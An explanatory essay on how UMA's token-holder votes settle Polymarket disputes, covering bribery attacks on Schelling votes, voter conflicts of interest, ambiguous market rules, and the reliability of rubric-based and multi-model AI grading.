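Buterin thinks altruism may also explain why Bitcoin has survived. At the time, its miners, the people whose computers add transactions to the blockchain, earned 25 bitcoins for extending the version that won and nothing for extending one that lost. An attacker could have promised to pay 25.01 bitcoins, if his version lost, to anyone who had extended it. By the same reasoning, Buterin says, Schelling votes may work in practice despite the flaw in theory.

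Even corruptible voters can make the attack expensive. Dal Bó considers people who suffer a personal loss η from voting the wrong way, such as guilt or damage to their reputation, even when their votes make no difference. To capture his committee of three, the briber must then pay at least 3η or 2(η + θ), whichever is less, even when the attack succeeds. Of these defences, this one most directly removes the free attack. It requires voters to know that they are voting falsely and to feel bad about it or fear for their reputation. Public votes help because other people can see who voted falsely.

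### Making the promise believable

The briber owes money only if the attack fails, when he has least reason to pay, and voters can hardly take him to court. Buterin suggested that he could make his promise credible through his reputation, a trusted intermediary or a blockchain program. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) built programs that replace the intermediary. A program holds the briber's money and automatically pays anyone who proves that she did what he wanted.

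Their programs are aimed at Ethereum's validators, who deposit money and vote on which version of the blockchain is correct. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that an attacker could cause a temporary split by offering validators bribes of less than 0.09 ether, or about $334, if the attacker were in the right position at the right time and enough validators accepted. They say a long-term takeover would cost as much as all of the deposits, about $115 billion, but that many people wrongly believe this of any attack. The programs show that a briber can make a promise credible without anyone having to trust him, although they don't target votes about the truth.

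Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built a prototype that also conceals who is selling votes. They studied DAOs, organisations that make decisions by votes of their token holders. They thought the technique wasn't yet a threat, because a few large holders controlled most DAOs, but they proved that the risk of widespread bribery grows as voting power spreads out.

*Votes as buy orders* explains why small holders are cheap to bribe. A voter who helps an attacker suffers only a small part of the damage but keeps the whole bribe. Suppose a false ruling would wipe $10 million off a token's value, and a voter owns 0.1% of the tokens. The ruling would cost her $10,000, but if her vote has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, selling it costs her only $10 on average. Spreading tokens widely makes it harder for one holder to dominate a vote, but it also makes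 each vote cheaper to buy. DAO members already trade votes, and *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes channels ranging from private deals to auctions and open vote-selling platforms.

### Buying tokens, borrowing them and betting

An attacker who buys tokens loses money if the attack lowers their price, while a briber leaves that loss to the voters. Borrowing tokens similarly shifts the loss to the lender, who gets them back after the vote. FXStreet's *Vitalik thinks token based decentralized governance is holding DeFi back* (2021) quotes Buterin's warning that such a borrower has "governance power without economic interest". UMA's one-week wait to withdraw staked tokens makes borrowing slower and more expensive, but doesn't stop a briber from paying people who have already staked their own.

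A voter who has bet on the result can profit from voting falsely without a bribe. Suppose she has staked 100,000 UMA tokens worth $1 each and holds Polymarket shares that will pay $50,000 if the false answer is accepted. In the earlier UMA example, a holder of 10,000 tokens ended up 12.5 tokens worse off by voting with the minority instead of the majority, so doing the same would cost this voter 125 tokens, or $125. Ignoring any fall in the token's price, she gains on average by voting falsely if her vote has more than a 0.25% chance of deciding the result. If the false ruling cut the token's price by 20%, she would lose $20,000 on her tokens but collect $50,000 on her bet.

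She can even place the bet after the truth is known. Liu and colleagues point out that shares in the losing outcome may then trade for almost nothing. At two cents each, her 50,000 shares would cost $1,000. Rules against bribery wouldn't apply to her, because nobody has paid her for her vote.

### How much stake a market needs

Liu and colleagues' security condition covers voters with bets of their own as well as voters whom an outside trader pays. It compares the most that any group of voters could gain with what they would lose. Let π be the gain from a false result, W the value of the stake behind the vote, and α the share of votes needed to control it. The attackers put at least αW at risk, so the attack can't make a profit if

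W ≥ π / α.

At UMA's threshold of 65%, a market in which attackers could gain $1 million needs about $1.54 million of stake behind it.

The condition works only if voters lose their stakes for supporting a falsehood that wins. In the p + epsilon attack, a successful briber pays nothing because the mechanism rewards the voters who helped him. If the trusted reviewer in Liu and colleagues' proposal took those voters' stakes afterwards, the briber would have to compensate them, which would cost him at least as much as he gained. The proposal assumes that somebody always reports a false result to the reviewer and that the reviewer always rules correctly. The reviewer doesn't reverse the payout, but the confiscated stakes can go to the people who lost money.

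The same stake may also have to protect several markets at once. If false results in two markets are worth $600,000 each, $1 million at risk is enough to protect either one but not both, because voters who cheat in both gain $1.2 million and can lose their $1 million only once. Liu and colleagues therefore add up the demands on each voter's stake across all the markets it supports.

Open interest, the total value of a market's unsettled bets, is used to estimate how much an attacker could gain. Suppose traders hold 1 million "yes" shares and 1 million "no" shares, with $1 set aside for each pair. The open interest is $1 million, and the ruling decides which side gets it. An attacker who had bought every losing share at two cents each would make $980,000 from a false ruling. Most attackers would hold only some of those shares, so open interest usually overstates the gain. It can also understate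 the gain, because it leaves out bets on other sites and bets placed later.

Trading volume differs from open interest because it counts a share again each time someone sells it. The $7 million often quoted for a disputed market on a Ukrainian minerals deal in March 2025 is trading volume, so it doesn't measure how much an attacker could have gained.

Liu and colleagues applied their condition to 3,029 Polymarket markets whose proposed outcomes someone had challenged before June 2026. They compared each market's open interest at the time of the challenge with the value of UMA voters' stakes. In 24 markets, or 0.8%, the condition required more stake than all the voters combined had. By this measure, an attacker could have gained more from a false result in these markets than the value of the stake needed to control the vote, though this doesn't mean that anyone attacked them.

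The other 3,005 markets weren't necessarily safe. The test treats a voter's whole stake as at risk, but UMA takes nothing from a majority that votes falsely. The test also treats each market separately, even though the same tokens may back several votes at once. Both simplifications make UMA look safer than it is, while using open interest probably has the opposite effect.

The size of market that UMA can protect also changes with the price of its token. The dollar value of voters' stakes fell after 2025, and on some of the dates that Liu and colleagues examined, it was below the roughly $7.7 million that their condition requires for a market with $5 million of open interest.

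Even when there is enough stake, its owners must be willing to check the facts. Liu and colleagues assumed that checking costs each voter an average of $0.20, $1 or $4. They estimated that total rewards of about $20, $120 or $480 per market would attract enough stake for 99% of the markets that could meet the condition. The rewards are low because one or a few large holders often have enough stake between them, so a market could meet the condition with only one person checking the answer. Liu and colleagues also assumed that anyone who checks finds the correct outcome, and they excluded ambiguous markets, which may not have one.

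## What do the records of disputed votes show?

The blockchain stores every proposal, dispute and vote that settles a Polymarket market through UMA, so outsiders can count them. Disputes are rare, though the published rates differ by a factor of five. Nechepurenko found 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed outcomes (1.0%). *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,334 for 2,123,464 (0.2%). Polymarket says that 0.21% of its markets led to a UMA vote in the 12 months to May 2026, according to *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), a Barron's investigation.

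### Three ways to count disputes

The first two figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. Jia and colleagues counted up to 1 September 2026, while Nechepurenko stopped about 13 million blocks earlier, probably in late 2025. If both studies covered the same contracts, the months in between had 2,730 disputes among 1,964,017 proposals, a rate of 0.14%. The two datasets may not match exactly, but the rate has clearly fallen from the 1.3% or so that UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) reported in August 2025.

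Polymarket's figure resembles the second one partly by coincidence, because it counts markets that reach a vote, not disputes. Suppose 1,000 markets close. Six have a dispute over the first proposal, and two of those six have another over the second proposal. That makes 8 disputes among 1,006 proposals, or 0.8%, but only 0.6% of the markets had a dispute and only 0.2% needed a vote to settle them. UMA's voting record could contain eight votes, since first disputes also go to its voters.

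The number of disputes has grown even as the dispute rate has fallen. Devor reports 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 markets went to arbitration between January and mid-May 2026, exceeding the total for 2025.

### Proposals made too early

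Most disputes have little to do with conflicting evidence. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 by what the voters decided.

| Decision | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 53.93% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.77% |
| No | 640 | 19.26% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.05% |

"Too early" means the market's rules didn't yet allow an answer, even if the proposed answer might later prove right. Polymarket made this mistake easy by asking UMA for an answer as soon as it created a market, which could be months before the event. People had a reason to hurry, since the reward went to whoever proposed the accepted answer. Nechepurenko found that after a dispute, the typical replacement proposal arrived within 5 to 48 minutes, depending on the version of the contracts. If the first proposal was premature, one made half an hour later probably was too.

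Liu and colleagues treat these cases as benign, but some may have been traps. UMA says that experienced users sometimes encouraged newcomers to propose a wrong answer, then disputed it to win part of the newcomer's bond. Either way, the vote prevented a premature payout. But these questions are fairly easy, and voters who can tell that an event hasn't happened yet may still do badly on the other 46%.

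### The minerals vote

In the best-known failure, UMA's voters chose "yes" when they could have chosen "too early". The market asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. The two governments had settled on a draft in February, but the signing fell through after their presidents quarrelled at the White House. Somebody proposed "yes" anyway in March, and the voters upheld the proposal after others challenged it. Liu and colleagues use this as their main example of a failed settlement, because public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed. The governments signed one on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

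Press reports at the time attributed about 25% of the votes to a single holder with 5 million tokens in three accounts. Polymarket called the ruling unprecedented and said it contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but refused to refund the losers, saying the market itself hadn't failed. According to Devor, Polymarket did pay refunds in another case, after a vote it believed UMA had got wrong.

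A holder with 25% of the votes could not have won alone, because UMA's 65% threshold required holders of at least another 40% to vote "yes" as well. Some of them may have had bets of their own, but even those without bets had a reason to vote "yes". A voter who saw a large holder backing "yes" and expected the rest to follow would expect to lose money by voting "no", whatever she thought had happened in Kyiv. From the published votes, we therefore can't distinguish an attack by one trader from a vote in which people correctly guessed what the others would do.

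Traders made a similar complaint about a market on whether the Trump administration would declassify files about UFOs in 2025. Voters settled it as "yes", and critics accused large holders of pushing that answer through without any newly declassified files. This accusation is harder to judge, because what counts as declassifying a file is more open to argument than whether two governments have signed a deal.

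### How an announcement moved a vote

A later case shows more closely how voters influence each other. In March 2026 traders had about $12 million in contracts on whether President Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, that month. When reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the war in Iran, he said "I have". Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one.

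According to Devor, the market's odds of "yes" began to rise on the evening of 29 March, after someone with roughly 10% of UMA's votes announced on Discord that he was voting "yes". The odds reached 96.5% without any fresh news of a conversation. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two men had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market settled as "no".

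Although UMA hides the votes, a large holder and Polymarket both told voters what outcome to expect. Neither statement contained new evidence about a phone call. The voters who switched may have decided that Polymarket had read its own rules correctly, which would be a good reason to switch, or they may only have wanted to be in the majority. Voters don't always follow Polymarket, since they had gone against its clarification in the minerals case.

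Two of the voters in the Xi market held bets that would pay out on "no", and both voted "no".

### Voters with money on the result

Such conflicts of interest are common. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain data by Osipovich and Kessler (2026), is the most detailed study. It linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, as Chepkova reports. In nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* puts the number of such disputes at more than 300 over the previous year.

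Barron's found a much higher rate than the Journal. It took a random sample of 50 markets that UMA's voters had settled over four months, and in 36 of them, or 72%, somebody had voted while holding a bet. Chance can't explain the gap, because a sample of 50 could easily be off by 10 percentage points but hardly by 50. The practice may have become more common, or the Journal may have counted only voters whom it could link to a bet with more certainty. The Journal may also have included disputes that never decided a market. Both figures are more likely to be too low than too high, since traders can keep their bets in an account that nobody has linked to their tokens.

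In all 36 markets, the voters with bets voted for the outcome that would pay them. Honest voters would often do the same, because someone who has studied a question and concluded that the answer is "no" may well buy "no" shares and then vote "no". To detect dishonesty, an investigator would need to find voters who backed an answer because they had bet on it, for example by comparing voters who had bets with equally well-informed voters who had none. Neither newspaper reports such a comparison.

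Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcomes and were "meaningless to the final resolution". That is a reasonable reply if the votes mattered only through their weight in the count, but it's less convincing if they also persuaded other voters. The Xi market suggests that a large holder can persuade others by announcing a vote. Polymarket replied that voters who support a wrong answer lose part of their stake, but the winnings from a modest bet would easily exceed a penalty as small as the 0.1% that UMA took at launch.

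A prominent trader known as Scout admitted to the Journal that he regularly voted on markets in which he had positions, and defended this by saying that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters to which he belonged, removed him over allegations of market manipulation. His argument is self-serving but has some merit. Checking an obscure question takes time, UMA pays little for it, and the people who have already done the work are often those who bet. Excluding them might leave the vote to people who would just follow the debate on Discord.

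#### Ten wallets

The Journal also found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* describes a similar concentration in nine anonymous wallets. Together, those holders could block any answer. They would need some votes from others to impose their own, though perhaps not many.

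The votes may be even more concentrated than they appear, because one owner can split tokens across several wallets, as the holder in the minerals case reportedly did. But a wallet can also hold tokens that belong to many people, which would have the opposite effect. Influence has become cheaper to buy. UMA's token had fallen 98% from its peak to 51 cents by May 2026, when Devor put the value of all tokens at about $46 million. At that price, the 5 million tokens attributed to the minerals holder would have cost about $2.6 million, not counting any effect of the purchase itself on the price.

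### Restricting who may propose

UMA and Polymarket changed the process in August 2025. Polymarket can now restrict a market so that only addresses on an approved list, the whitelist, may propose an outcome. PolymarketGuide's *Why the Changes Were Made* names the minerals market among the controversies behind the reform and adds that Polymarket wanted more control over how its markets settle.

The change restricts who can propose a resolution, though some accounts have mistaken it for a limit on voting. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), the governance proposal behind the change, still lets anyone raise a dispute and still sends disputes to UMA's stakers. *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (The Block, 2025) confirms that only proposing is restricted. It describes the change as a probable response to large holders influencing outcomes, but a whitelist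 of proposers does not affect their votes. Whoever controlled the minerals vote could have done the same under the new rules once a dispute had sent the question to the token holders.

The whitelist looks well designed to reduce careless and premature proposals. At launch it contained 37 addresses, including some belonging to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA. Each address had made at least 20 proposals in the previous three months, with an accuracy above 95%. Together the 37 had made 96% of all proposals, and 99.7% of theirs were accurate, compared with 85.8% of everyone else's. In every 10,000 proposals, there were therefore about 29 errors in the 9,600 from these addresses and 57 in the 400 from others. If the 37 had made all 10,000 with the same accuracy, there would have been about 30 errors instead of 86, or 65% fewer.

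The actual fall was close to that. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports 59% fewer incorrect proposals and 68% fewer disputes in the first month of enforcement, which began on 5 September, than in August. UMA had chosen the 37 for their good recent results, and some of them had probably been lucky, so one would expect a slightly smaller improvement. The size of the fall fits the explanation well, but the figures compare only two months, with no control group, and a different mix of markets could have contributed.

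UMA then relaxed the requirement to five proposals in six months with 95% accuracy, and the whitelist grew to 177 addresses by November 2025. The whitelist may partly explain the lower dispute rate over the following year. A large increase in the number of markets, many of them presumably easy to settle, probably also contributed.

"Accurate" here presumably means that a proposal matched the final result, since there is nothing else to compare it with. By that standard, a false answer counts as accurate if nobody challenged it or if voters wrongly upheld it. A proposal of "no" in the minerals market would have counted as inaccurate. The whitelist therefore favours people who are good at predicting what UMA will accept. This hardly matters for a football score, but on contested questions it could make proposers more reluctant to disagree with the largest voters.

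### The lawsuit and the rules in December 2026

Traders have also gone to court. In July, Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding the truth is open to manipulation. Liu and colleagues cite a report from the same month, probably about the same suit, that traders were suing over a "no" ruling on whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin. Strategy made the sale before the market's deadline but disclosed it afterwards.

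A complaint contains only one side's allegations, so the suit doesn't yet add evidence that anyone manipulated a vote. It could eventually produce some, because a court can order people to hand over messages and identify account owners, information that blockchain data doesn't contain.

Polymarket still uses UMA for most questions on its international site, and its current documentation describes the same procedure as before. Markets on whether a price will rise or fall now use an automatic price feed from Chainlink, another oracle company, and need no voters. Polymarket's newer US platform doesn't use UMA, and its competitor Kalshi makes the final decision on its own markets.

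The documentation also still says that anyone can propose an outcome, but according to PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist*, most Polymarket markets accept proposals only from approved addresses. A newcomer can qualify by making accurate proposals on the other markets. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* keeps the threshold at five proposals and 95% accuracy, but gives Risk Labs discretion over the list and the criteria.

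OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) examined contracts that set no limit on how long a market can remain unsettled if the operator who has to finalise the result doesn't act. A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also set the result directly, though Nechepurenko cautions that having this function doesn't prove anyone has used it. Token holders therefore needn't always make the final decision. A trusted administrator could in principle correct another minerals vote, but traders would then have to rely on Polymarket instead of the voters.

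One example is a market from early December 2026 on whether, by the end of the year, anyone will move bitcoin out of wallets that the analytics company Arkham attributes to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator. Two people proposed "yes" and others challenged both proposals, so the market went to final review, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026). If no such transfer has happened, "too early" would be the natural answer, because one could still take place before the deadline.

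### Errors that leave no trace

All of these figures describe what the process decided, and none measures how often it was right. Nechepurenko calls a result final when nobody can change it through the ordinary challenge route, and says explicitly that this isn't a claim about its truth. Most disputed questions have no separate answer key. The minerals case is unusual because events outside the market later made the answer fairly clear.

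The 99.8% of proposals that nobody disputed are no easier to assess. Suppose half of the 4,334 disputes that Jia and colleagues counted were against wrong proposals, so challengers caught 2,167 errors. If that was 90% of all errors, they missed about 240. If it was only half, they missed another 2,167. The number of disputes is the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the dispute rate which is closer to the truth. Few people have a reason to check a market with little betting, and about a quarter of the markets in the dataset have no recorded trades, partly because older records are incomplete.

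Independently checking a random sample of undisputed markets would help settle the matter. This would be easy for sports results and prices, which anyone can look up, but much harder for questions like whether two presidents had a private conversation.

Bribery could be even harder to find. Lambur has told DL News that he hasn't seen any evidence of collusion. But voters can make private deals with traders that never appear on a blockchain, and a successful p + epsilon attack leaves no payments to discover, because the briber ends up owing nothing. The promise would be harder to hide, because a briber who doesn't already know the large holders has to make it to many people, any of whom could publish it. The lack of a documented case is therefore some evidence that open bribery of this kind is rare, but much weaker evidence against a quiet agreement among ten wallets.

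A fork in Augur would leave better evidence about a contested result than a UMA vote does, because it keeps both answers and anyone can see which one traders choose once more facts are known. But forks are meant to be extremely rare, so even a complete record of one would be little help in estimating how often ordinary disputes end in the wrong answer.

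## What happens when the question itself is ambiguous?

In some of Polymarket's largest disputes, traders mostly agreed about what had happened but argued about what the rules meant, so checking more facts would not have settled the disputes.

### A suit, a sale and a peace deal

In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He had dressed in military style since Russia's invasion, but that June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that some traders called this a suit, while others said it lacked traditional elements such as a tie or matching pieces. The case for "yes" is that "suit" is an everyday word and several news outlets used it for this outfit, according to Protos' *Strategy’s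 BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026). The case for "no" is that traders could reasonably expect the conventional meaning, since a looser one would cover almost any jacket worn with trousers. UMA's voters chose "no". Investigating what he wore could not have helped them, because everyone had seen the photographs and the dispute was over the meaning of "suit".

Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any of it by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May (The Defiant, *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle*, 2026). Holders of "yes" shares argued that a sale in May counted regardless of when it became public. Holders of "no" shares replied that nothing had confirmed a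 sale before the deadline. Polymarket sided with the "no" holders in a note on the market's page, and UMA's voters settled the market as "no" on 3 June.

The wording seems to favour "yes", because it referred to a sale, not an announcement, and the filing appeared before the market paid out. The best argument for "no" is that a market has to close at some point, and if later evidence always counted, nobody could safely pay out on an event that apparently hadn't happened. That is a reason to set a cutoff date for new evidence, but it hardly justifies ignoring a filing that came out the next day. The same filing settled the versions of the market with June and December deadlines as "yes". Coin Insider points out that for the June market both the sale and the disclosure fell within the deadline, so the two results are at least consistent.

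The rules were more detailed for a market on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a permanent peace deal. According to Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*, a deal had to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or use equivalent language. Explicitly temporary agreements did not count. On 14 June 2026, the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that the memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations" but committed both countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days.

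The best argument for "yes" is that this phrase is very close to what the rules required. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) quotes Trump's threat on 17 June to resume bombing if he disliked the deal. That threat and the attacks that followed are weak evidence for "no", because the rules concerned what the agreement stated, not whether the peace would last. The better argument for "no" is that the rules excluded deals without a "definitive agreement" to end hostilities on a lasting basis. A memorandum that leaves the final agreement to later talks arguably falls short of that.

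According to Ynetnews, the version of the market with a 15 June deadline required an official signing, or announcements by both governments that they had signed, and Trump did not sign until 17 June. Supporters of "yes" pointed to his 14 June post calling the deal complete, and to a statement by Iran's Supreme National Security Council that the two countries had finalised it. Finalising a deal isn't signing it, so if Ynetnews describes the rules correctly, "no" had a better case for this deadline than for the later ones. But the text on Accrue's page only required the countries to "agree".

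UMA's voters settled the market as "yes", and Struct (2026), a market data site, lists the versions with later deadlines as "yes" too. The Block reported during the vote that more than 99% of the voting power supported "yes". A losing trader calculated that seven holders cast half of the votes, but with a result that lopsided, nearly all the other votes must have been "yes" too.

### Why incentives can't settle a reading

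A voter who has studied the photographs, the filing or the memorandum still has to guess how other voters will read the rule, and so do traders. According to The Defiant, "yes" shares in the Strategy market cost about 12 cents after the filing showed that the sale had happened. Traders can't have had much doubt about the sale, so the low price must mostly have reflected how they expected the voters to decide.

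Raising the penalty for minority votes makes this worse. Suppose a voter is convinced that the sale counts but sees only a 40% chance that the majority will agree. As before, she earns P for voting with the majority and loses D for voting against it. If q is the chance that her own reading wins, switching to the other one raises her average earnings by

(1 − 2q)(P + D),

which is 0.2 (P + D) here. With P and D both equal to 1, following her own judgment costs her 0.4. If the penalty rises to 100, it costs her 20.2. A voter who would give up 1 to vote as she thinks right does so in the first case but not in the second. A penalty can discourage mistakes only if one of the votes is a mistake, and when the wording supports both readings, neither is. The 99% vote on Iran could mean that nearly all voters found "yes" the natural reading, or that they expected each other to choose it.

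Ambiguity also weakens two of the defences against bribery (voters' guilt and the fear that the token's price will fall) because both depend on people recognising a false ruling.

Liu and colleagues leave ambiguous markets out of their guarantees for a related reason. Their trusted reviewer takes the stakes of voters who were objectively wrong, but in the suit market, a voter who paid to check the facts would learn more about the jacket without learning whether it counts as a suit. If a reviewer punished one side anyway, voters in later markets would try to predict the reviewer instead of the majority. Rulings might become more consistent, but they would follow the reviewer's reading of the question.

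### Writing the rule more carefully

Polymarket tries to prevent such disputes by giving each market a named source, an end date and rules for edge cases. According to Nechepurenko, these take precedence over the market's title.

Naming a source to settle a question replaces it with the easier question of what the source shows. In 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether the US Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March, and the rules named a website that tracked the cuts. Protos reports that the site showed more than $3 billion, but that the figure rested on false claims by the department. Voters then had to choose between following the rules and settling the market by what was true. An evaluator who names a source should therefore decide in advance what happens if the source is wrong.

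A single cutoff is often not enough, because an event can happen before it and be disclosed after it. A rule that counted any sale Strategy made by 31 May and disclosed by 15 June would have settled that market without argument, though traders would have waited two more weeks for a "no".

Edge-case rules work well for cases the author foresees. After the Iran memorandum was announced, Polymarket opened a market on whether Trump would physically sign it. The rules, which Struct reproduces, exclude electronic signatures, count later versions of the same agreement, and state how the market resolves if the signing goes ahead without him. The market on a permanent peace also had a rule for temporary deals, but the memorandum had features of both a permanent peace and a temporary deal.

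Wen and colleagues doubt that clearer wording would prevent many disputes. They gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones and asked them to predict which were which. The best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from events, conflicting reports and late confirmation. Their conclusion probably understates the importance of wording, because more than half of UMA's votes concern premature proposals, which even perfect wording might not prevent, and because a word can look clear until something happens that it doesn't quite fit. For example, few people reading the suit market's rules in May would have foreseen an argument about that jacket.

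#### Splitting the money

UMA's voters can also answer "unknown", which pays 50 cents for every share on either side. This even split favors traders who bought the cheaper side. In the Strategy market, someone who bought "yes" at 12 cents would have gained 38 cents a share, and someone who bought "no" at 89 cents would have lost 39. Traders with nearly worthless shares would have a reason to make a clear question look ambiguous. Cancelling the market and refunding what people paid would avoid that windfall, but traders who had already sold at a profit would have to give the money back. Either way, somebody still has to decide that the question is ambiguous, and UMA does this through another vote in which people predict each other's answers.

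### Changing the rule after people have bet

When Polymarket clarifies a rule, trading has often already begun. In records that end in late 2025, Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators, covering fewer than 1% of the 185,550 questions. He matched each clarification to the requests for an answer that it could affect. In 83% of the 1,711 resulting pairs, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an outcome. Polymarket's newer contracts create the request along with the market, so many traders had presumably placed their bets before the clarification.

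Clarifying a prediction market's rules moves money between traders even if nothing else has happened. Suppose traders hold a million shares on each side and a new sentence in the rules lowers the price of "yes" from 50 cents to 10. Holders of "yes" lose $400,000 and holders of "no" gain it. Anyone who knew about the sentence beforehand could have profited.

The creator's power over the outcome depends on when it clarifies the question. If Polymarket had said in early May that a sale counted only once it was public, nobody would have known whom this would help, and traders could have adjusted their bets. It posted its note after the deadline, during the dispute. The sale was public by then, so Polymarket's choice of reading decided who won. Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued in New York on 3 July. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of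 Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), they allege that the note added a requirement to the original rules, which named information from Strategy as the primary source.

Polymarket's documentation says that added context shouldn't change a question's fundamental intent, but Polymarket itself judges whether it does. The contracts let anyone post an update, and a comment in the code tells users to consider those from the question's creator. UMA's voters can ignore a clarification, as they did in the minerals market, although many followed Polymarket's statement about Trump and Xi. Traders have no formal say unless they also hold UMA tokens. One remedy would be to allow clarifications only until the event occurs and to treat anything still unclear afterwards as grounds for a split or a refund. That would limit the creator's power, but more markets would end without a clear winner.

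### Rubrics and the people who apply them

Developers face the same problem when they grade AI outputs with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must do. Suppose a rubric requires "safe" medical advice, and a model declines to give a drug dose and recommends seeing a doctor. One grader may call this safe because the patient can't take a wrong dose. Another may call it unsafe because the patient may go untreated. They agree on what the model wrote but disagree on what "safe" means. Graders can also enforce unwritten requirements, as some of the coding tests in OpenAI's audit did.

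Another experiment by Wen and colleagues measured how consistently language models apply written rules. They gave five models 259 disputed markets that had since settled, told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, and asked for each answer three times. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in 36% of the markets, and Qwen Max in 4%. The majority answers of the best three models matched UMA's decisions in 88% to 90% of markets. This shows that models can often predict how UMA will interpret a rule, but it doesn't show that the interpretation is correct. The models may also have found later articles that revealed the result.

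Asking the same grader again helps to identify disagreements caused by a grader's own inconsistency. When GPT-4o gives two different answers under the same rules, the cause can't be a difference of values between graders. Qwen Max disagreed with UMA on 28 markets, and in at least 18 of them it gave the same answer all three times, so random variation doesn't explain most of its disagreements. It may have missed evidence, interpreted the rule differently or been right.

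With human graders, an evaluator can investigate the cause of a stable disagreement. If the graders agree once the evaluator shows them a fact that some of them overlooked, the disagreement was an error. If they agree once the evaluator tells them which meaning of "safe" to use, the wording caused the disagreement. If they still disagree about which meaning the rubric ought to use, they probably differ in values, for example in how much risk they would accept for a more useful answer.

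A majority vote doesn't distinguish graders' mistakes from real differences in preference. Suppose 60% of graders approve an answer. If the answer is good and the other 40% have made independent mistakes, a panel of 101 graders will reach the right verdict about 98% of the time. If instead 60% of people prefer direct advice and 40% prefer caution, the same panel will approve the answer just as reliably, but its verdict shows only which group is larger. An evaluator can report that split or accept more than one answer. Benchmarks with a single official label don't allow this. When both candidate answers are acceptable, as on some items in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a model still loses a point for choosing the one the label doesn't favour.

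## When AI graders agree, is that evidence that they are right?

An evaluator who doesn't trust a single LLM judge can ask several and take the majority verdict. Suppose three graders each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time, because all three are right on 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on only 0.8%.

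Shared errors remove this gain. Suppose the graders are always all right or all wrong together on some share of the questions and judge the rest independently, with each still right 80% of the time. In this example, that share equals the correlation between any two graders' errors.

| Correlation between errors | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 98.5% |
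| 0.3 | 86.7% | 90.1% |
| 0.6 | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

When the correlation between graders is 0.6, voting improves accuracy by less than four percentage points, and a unanimous verdict is only slightly more reliable than a single grader's.

The correlation between pairs of graders doesn't fully determine how accurate their majority vote is. Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time, and each pair is wrong together on 10% of questions, which is a correlation of 0.375. If every pair fails on the same 10%, the majority is right 90% of the time. If each pair fails on a different 10% while the third grader is right, the majority is right only 70% of the time, which is worse than a single grader. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes the general point that pairwise correlations don't determine how often every model fails at once. In its tests of up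 to 67 models, all of them failed on 5.2% of problems from a mathematics benchmark, but at least one was right on each of 130 graduate-level science questions.

### Three models and 1,189 settled questions

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested a panel of models on the kind of question that UMA's voters decide. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, judged the outcomes of 1,189 questions that the prediction market Kalshi had already settled. For each question, all three received the same web sources, up to ten, and answered yes or no with a stated confidence.

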